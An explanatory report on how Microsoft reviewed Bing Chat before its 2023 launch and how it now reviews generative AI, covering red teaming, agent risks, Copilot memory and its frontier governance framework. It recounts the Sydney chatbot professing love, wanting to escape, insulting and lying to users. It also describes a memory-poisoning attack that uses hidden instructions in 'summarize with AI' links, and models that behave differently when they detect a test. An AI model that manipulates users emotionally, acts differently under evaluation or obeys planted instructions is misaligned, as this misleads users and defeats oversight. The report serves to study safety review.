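Microsoft launched the preview on 7 February 2023, according to Udayavani's *India among top three markets for ChatGPT integrated AI-powered Bing preview* (2023). Only a limited group of users had access at first. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it was in love with him, and that he was not happily married. Other users found that it could insult them, lie to them and sulk, according to a Verge report reproduced in Techyes' *Openai microsoft bing ai warning gpt 4*.

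Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of search and AI, blamed the length of the conversations. He wrote that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to inaccurate answers or an unintended tone.

This is plausible because a language model generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including Microsoft's hidden instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier answers. If the instructions are 1,000 words long and each exchange adds 200 words, the instructions make up half the text after five exchanges but only 9 per cent after 50. By then, any odd or angry replies have also become part of the pattern that the model continues.

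Microsoft therefore limited conversations to five turns, Windows Central reported, and soon announced that it would raise the limit. The chatbot also began politely ending conversations when someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney. The limit was crude, and The Verge reported in June that it had taken months of work before people could have long exchanges with the chatbot again. But the limit was quick to introduce and needed no new technology, so Microsoft could have launched with it if its reviewers had known about the problem.

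The main dispute about the review is whether Microsoft could have known about the problem beforehand. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Parakhin called the problem a genuine surprise and said the team had been focusing on accuracy, security and responsible AI issues. He claimed there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" from the earlier markets, but later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases, according to Semafor.

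Scott had a point about laboratories. Paid testers have a list of dangers to look for and limited time for each one, so few would spend an evening discussing a chatbot's feelings. Yusuf Mehdi, who led Microsoft's consumer marketing, made a similar argument that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Peter Lee had defended public testing on much the same grounds after Tay.

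But Microsoft had already been testing Sydney on the public in India, and Gupta reported hostile behaviour about eleven weeks before the launch. Public testing had exposed the problem, as Mehdi said it should, but nobody at Microsoft passed the complaint to the developers. One forum post would have been easy to miss among so many users, and Gupta's aggressive messages might have led a busy employee to dismiss it. Kokotajlo's account is more damaging to Microsoft because he described a series of reports that reached the DSB. If he is right, people at both companies knew about the strange behaviour before the wider release.

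Microsoft also had a more general reason to expect trouble because, as Semafor pointed out, stories of chatbots misbehaving when provoked were already familiar across the industry. Semafor argued that companies should disclose more about how they had built and tested their chatbots, though it did not think they had to withdraw every one that behaved oddly. Microsoft did not initially disclose the tests in India, even though transparency is one of its six AI principles.

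The evidence shows that Microsoft had received at least one clear example of the behaviour, and a warning from OpenAI that strange responses would take time to fix. The failure was therefore at least partly in how Microsoft handled reports, as it would be a year later when Shane Jones sent ORA examples of harmful images. The evidence does not show that Microsoft foresaw the specific effect of long conversations.

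### What each body contributed

| Body | Did it review Bing Chat before the launch? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft says a predecessor approved the GPT-4 technology by early 2023; the board apparently did not approve the 2022 test | No known delay or condition |
| Office of Responsible AI | Its rules applied, but its own part is unclear | Probably influenced the testing and the information given to users |
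| Sensitive uses review | Unknown | None known |
| Aether | It studied GPT-4; a review of Bing Chat itself is unknown | No published result |
| Product teams and attack testers | Yes, in numerous rounds before the preview, according to Microsoft | Filters, instructions, links to sources and a staged release |

Microsoft's two accounts of the DSB do not quite match. In 2023 it wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4, but it did not date that review. In 2024 Shaw said the board's predecessor had approved the Bing release. The simplest explanation is that the companies were already following the procedure in early 2023 but gave the body its present name or form later. In that case, the joint review took place before the February launch but after the test in India had exposed the public to the model.

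ORA's role is harder to establish. Smith's "policy experts" may well have included its staff, but Microsoft did not say in its 2023 statement that ORA had approved Bing Chat. The product did have features that the Responsible AI Standard calls for, such as an interface that identified the chatbot as AI and helped people understand its limitations. ORA's rules therefore probably affected the chatbot, whether or not anyone from the office examined it.

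Aether's experts were probably studying GPT-4 while Microsoft was preparing to put it into Bing, since they examined the model months before its general release in March 2023. They could have warned executives about long conversations, but no published account says whether they did.

The executives above these bodies were committed to the product. Smith and Scott defended the release in public. Microsoft had cut back the Ethics and Society team four months before the launch, citing pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

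Bing Chat's impact assessment could answer many of the remaining questions. If Microsoft followed its own Standard, that document records who reviewed the chatbot, whether the team thought it met a trigger and which risks they expected. The team should also have updated the assessment before the February preview. By then, Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's support forum for more than two months.

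## How does Microsoft review generative products now?

Microsoft now reviews generative AI models, products and features centrally before release. The team that built the system answers factual questions about it, and the answers determine which requirements apply. Experts then examine the team's test results. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 of these reviews, about 30 per cent of which related to AI agents. It does not publish how many launches the reviewers refused or delayed.

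A general-purpose chatbot qualifies for review under this process because it generates text. Nobody has to decide first whether it could cause significant injury, a question the sensitive uses review left open.

### From the first questions to approval

Microsoft adopted its first requirements specifically for generative AI in 2023. Its responsible AI experts also combined the evaluation and approval of releases into one process, according to Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*. They review what a team has done to identify, measure and reduce risks, using evidence that includes the results of red teaming (attack testing) and threat modelling, in which developers work out how an attacker could abuse a system.

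Microsoft reported in 2025 that teams had submitted more than 1,300 cases in 2024. To handle the volume, Champs and other employees helped teams prepare for review, and a new workflow tool put the requirements of the Responsible AI Standard in one place. That September, the company added a dashboard to track which requirements teams had completed.

The number of cases then nearly doubled, and Microsoft automated more of the first step. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and the system sends them the requirements for their product's level of risk. Suppose one team is adding a button that summarises a spreadsheet and another is building a chatbot that talks to teenagers and remembers what they tell it. Both teams can say who will use their product and whether it stores conversations, and they don't have to judge how dangerous it is. The chatbot team would presumably get a much longer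 list of requirements.

Factual questions make it harder for a team to dismiss a risk. But the people who write the routing rules now judge risk for hundreds of products at once, and one bad rule could send a whole class of them to a less demanding review. Microsoft has added quality checks for this reason, though it doesn't report how many wrong assignments they caught.

| | Pre-release review | Sensitive uses review |
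|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A team plans to release something that uses generative AI | A foreseeable use or misuse meets one of the three triggers |
| What it covers | Generative AI only | Any kind of AI, including systems built for one customer |
| Where the requirements come from | Standard sets for each level of risk | Standard requirements, plus others written for the case |
| Who approves | Microsoft does not name an approver for ordinary products | ORA or the expert panel, with executives deciding the hardest cases |

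A bank's lending model that only calculates scores would need a sensitive uses review but not a generative one. Some products go through both reviews. Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices, is generative and also met the criteria for a sensitive use. Its reviewers worried that people would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain. The developers therefore made the chatbot ask follow-up questions, a safeguard that a standard list of requirements would probably not have produced. More than 250 clinicians helped to evaluate the chatbot, as did members of the public.

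Final approval is the least clear part of the pre-release review. Microsoft writes that experts give teams "recommendations and requirements", and that "assessment teams" examine the results at release checkpoints. It doesn't name the people who can refuse approval, or explain what happens when a vice president disagrees with them.

The published numbers don't show whether reviewers have refused any releases. Microsoft's 2026 report describes the 2,500 cases as submissions in one passage and as releases that it assessed in another. The wording is probably loose, but read literally it would mean that every submission became a release and that reviewers refused none. There is some evidence that tests can stop a product. The team behind Ask Microsoft, a chatbot that helps customers on the company's website, halts deployment if automated tests show that the quality of its answers falls below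 a set level. Microsoft doesn't say whether this has happened.

### What the tests have to show

The amount of independent testing depends on the risk. In its 2025 filing with the OECD, Microsoft said that its AI Red Team attacks high-risk models and products. For the rest, developers generally do their own manual red teaming, which is checked in a "launch readiness assessment". The Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, which would have covered only about 5 per cent of that year's submissions even if each had dealt with a separate case. It carried out more than 100 in 2025, but the number of cases grew faster.

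Microsoft uses red teaming to find what can go wrong and automated measurement to estimate how often it does. For the measurement, one AI model plays a hostile user and converses with the product. Another reads the conversations and labels harmful replies, following instructions written by human experts. Staff compare a sample of its labels with human labels, then calculate the share of harmful replies.

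Microsoft ran similar tests on Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech. The model guessed sensitive facts about speakers, such as their personality or country of origin, in response to 27 per cent of test prompts. An instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4 per cent, but Microsoft released the model openly, so a developer could run it without the instruction. The company gives no maximum rate that the model had to stay within.

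Microsoft researchers have found weaknesses in this kind of testing. One group reported that using an AI model as a judge can produce unreliable conclusions about safety. Another found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test, and comply with more harmful requests if a prompt seems to have no real consequences. A measured rate of 0.4 per cent could therefore be quite different from the rate in ordinary use.

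The most detailed published case concerns MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, models that make pictures from written descriptions. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and harm to children as the main risks, and removed such material from the training data. They then tested MAI-Image-1 in stages:

1. They attacked the model without any filters, and it produced some harmful images.
2. They switched on filters for both the prompts and the pictures.
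3. They ran a collection of hostile prompts and added detectors for the borderline images that got through.
4. They repeated the exercise with a public benchmark.
5. They looked separately at child safety, and found that the model could put children in a picture when nobody had asked for them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline".

The team responded to the last finding by making the filter stricter, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures. This is good evidence that a test result changed a product. Shane Jones reported a similar fault in Copilot Designer, which added sexualised women to pictures made from innocent prompts. A tester who tried only hostile prompts would have missed both faults.

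For MAI-Image-2, staff examined more than 2,000 pictures by hand and judged the risk low. Microsoft says that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful, but doesn't give the number. If it was five, the same rate would produce about 2,500 such pictures in every million. The harm would depend on what they showed. Microsoft gives one example, a mild one, of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Bing Image Creator's developers added another automated check on finished pictures when they built the model into their product.

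Agents need different tests because they take actions as well as answer questions. The roughly 750 agent cases in the latest year included systems that can use other software. Such a system could send a confidential file to the wrong person even if its reply is harmless. Microsoft now has developers consider whether an agent could misuse its tools, gain permissions it shouldn't have or interfere with other agents. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods.

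Outside researchers discovered a flaw that Microsoft's own checks had evidently missed. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual record in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched over 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The case supports the company's recent emphasis on monitoring products after release.

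### Memory in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, can keep information about its users from one conversation to the next. This creates a risk that chatbots without memory don't have, because an attacker may be able to make the assistant store false information. Microsoft's researchers identified one such attack, which they call AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "summarize with AI" button whose link contains a hidden instruction to favour a certain company.

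Memory lets the instruction affect more than one conversation. An employee could click the button in January and still get biased advice in June when choosing a supplier, with no obvious reason to connect the two.

Microsoft had to develop rules for persistent memory while it was building the feature. It wrote guidance in 2024 and 2025, then refined its policies using findings from a workshop with outside participants. The Red Team studied how attackers could plant false memories, and the company added memory safeguards to its security rules. After release, an automated system searches Copilot's logs for signs of memory poisoning.

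Microsoft (2025) told customers that Copilot would start using people's chat history to personalise its answers, and that users could control this in their settings. The release was gradual, with a preview due in mid-November 2025 and general availability in mid-September 2026. Microsoft revised the timetable on 1 September 2026 and thanked customers for their patience, which suggests a delay. It did not say that a review caused the change, so the revision is weak evidence that reviewers held the feature back.

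ORA's Emerging Technologies programme also covered memory in its early guidance. Microsoft dates the programme to 2025, but the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team was already drafting guidance on agents, audio and image editing in 2024. The launch probably gave existing work a more formal structure.

Early guidance can become a rule. ORA decides which new policies to develop based on reviews, red teaming, incidents and plans for future products. It then consults researchers, lawyers and engineers while another team builds the tools for applying the policy. Issuing guidance before rules makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but the first products may be released under advice that their developers don't have to follow.

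### Would the Sensitive Interactions Policy have caught Bing Chat?

In 2026 Microsoft reported a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which has rules on humanlike behaviour, emotional entanglement and young users to address the social and emotional risks of chatbots. The safeguards Microsoft lists for consumer products include hidden instructions, filters, special responses to people who mention suicide, age limits and parental controls.

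If this policy had existed in February 2023, it would have ruled out much of what Bing Chat said to Kevin Roose. By declaring its love for him and telling him that his marriage was unhappy, the chatbot claimed human feelings and encouraged entanglement. The policy applies less clearly to the insults to Deepa Gupta. Taking offence is humanlike behaviour, but calling a user paranoid doesn't encourage emotional dependence. Developers would probably have relied on ordinary abuse filters to block those insults.

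It is less certain that the policy would have applied at all. Microsoft writes that the policy addresses interactions involving "open-ended conversation, memory, and personalization across sessions". If a product needs all of these features to qualify, Bing Chat might not have qualified, since its outbursts happened within single conversations. If open-ended conversation is enough, the policy would clearly have covered it. The broader reading fits the policy's purpose better, because a person can become attached to a chatbot in a single long conversation.

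Even a policy that applied would have helped only if the developers had known about the behaviour. They had already given Bing Chat hidden instructions, which became less effective as conversations grew longer. Microsoft now runs automated tests that simulate conversations with several turns, but it does not say how many. A test that ended after five turns would probably have missed the problem, because Microsoft chose a five-turn limit to stop the outbursts.

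The tests for emotional harm are also immature. Microsoft has added a benchmark on AI companionship to its internal tests and is working with MLCommons, an industry and academic group, on shared ways to measure psychological risks. Until those shared measures exist, reviewers must rely heavily on judgement. On balance, Microsoft would have been much more likely to look for Bing Chat's behaviour before launch under today's arrangements, but might still have missed it.

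### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft has a separate procedure for its most capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI organisations made in May 2024. It is the only part of the current system that has published risk thresholds and specifies the level at which final approval is given.

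Under the February 2026 version, Microsoft starts with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them during and after a model's initial training, after later training, and before deployment. Strong results lead to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out the model's full abilities by giving it tools or extra training. They then rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

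A model is a medium risk for autonomy if it can do a few hours of a software engineer's work but needs help with complex errors. It is a high risk if it can complete several days of general work by itself, and a critical risk if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Developers add any safeguards the rating requires, and testers then assess the model again. Finally, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to approve deployment. They must be satisfied that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

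In 2026, Microsoft added loss of human control and large-scale manipulation to its 2025 framework, which now covers five dangers. The company is still researching how to test for these two and what level of risk to accept. Without thresholds, it is hard to see how a model could score high enough on either to trigger the promised pause.

The framework also has a gap in its coverage of OpenAI's models. It governs models that Microsoft develops, but it covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ calculations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Building GPT-4 into Bing with new instructions and filters would have fallen far below that threshold, so Microsoft would have had to rely on its own product tests and on the Deployment Safety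 Board, which it apparently bypassed in India.

### Reporting problems

Microsoft says its recent whistleblower update was meant to give employees confidence in reporting problems with AI, but it gives no details of the change. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation for employees who raise concerns about AI governance. Microsoft had already described an anonymous channel in 2025.

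These protections would have addressed only part of Jones's complaint. He signed his letters, so a lack of anonymity wasn't his problem, and Microsoft has not said whether the new process ensures that reports reach the people who can fix a product.

Microsoft also now has response plans for 13 kinds of AI incident. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Staff classed 13 per cent of cases as harm caused by AI and 7.4 per cent as "not a safety harm". A complaint like Gupta's would be more likely to reach an expert today if someone on the support forum passed it on, but the expert might still decide that a chatbot's rudeness was not a safety issue.

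Microsoft's account of its 2024 incidents raises some concern about how it classifies problems. It reported that every incident involved someone trying to misuse a product, and that none came from a malfunction or harmless use. Yet Jones spent early 2024 reporting harmful images that came from innocent prompts. Microsoft may have assigned his case to 2023, when he first raised it, or decided that it was not an incident.

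### Why Microsoft made these changes

| Change | Date | Reason Microsoft gives |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI requirements | 2023 | New risks from generative systems |
| Workflow tool and more help for teams | 2024 | Number of cases and amount of paperwork |
| Guidance on memory and agents | 2024–2025 | New capabilities and design questions |
| Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Voluntary commitments |
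| Emerging Technologies programme | 2025 | Rapid innovation and uncertainty about regulation |
| Framework update | February 2026 | EU, California and New York rules, and feedback |
| Sensitive Interactions Policy | Reported in 2026 | More people turning to chatbots for support |

Microsoft does not attribute any of these changes to Bing Chat. It most often cites growth in products and capabilities. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) described the previous year's investments as a way "to move at the speed of AI innovation". In its 2026 announcement, Microsoft gave new technology, uses, risks and regulation as reasons for rebuilding the Standard.

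Regulation has the clearest documented effect. Microsoft lists the new laws in the framework's record of changes, and it rewrote its templates for describing models partly to meet European and Californian rules. But it says the framework update did not reflect a shift in operational policy, so the laws may have changed what Microsoft documents and publishes more than how it tests its models.

Bing Chat probably had some influence on the 2023 requirements, because Microsoft wrote them in the year of the launch and could hardly have ignored its most public failure with generative AI. But Microsoft was also adding OpenAI's models to many other products that year, which would have been reason enough to write them. The Sensitive Interactions Policy looks more like a response to Sydney, but it came about three years later, after chatbots had gained memory and many people had begun asking them for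 personal advice.
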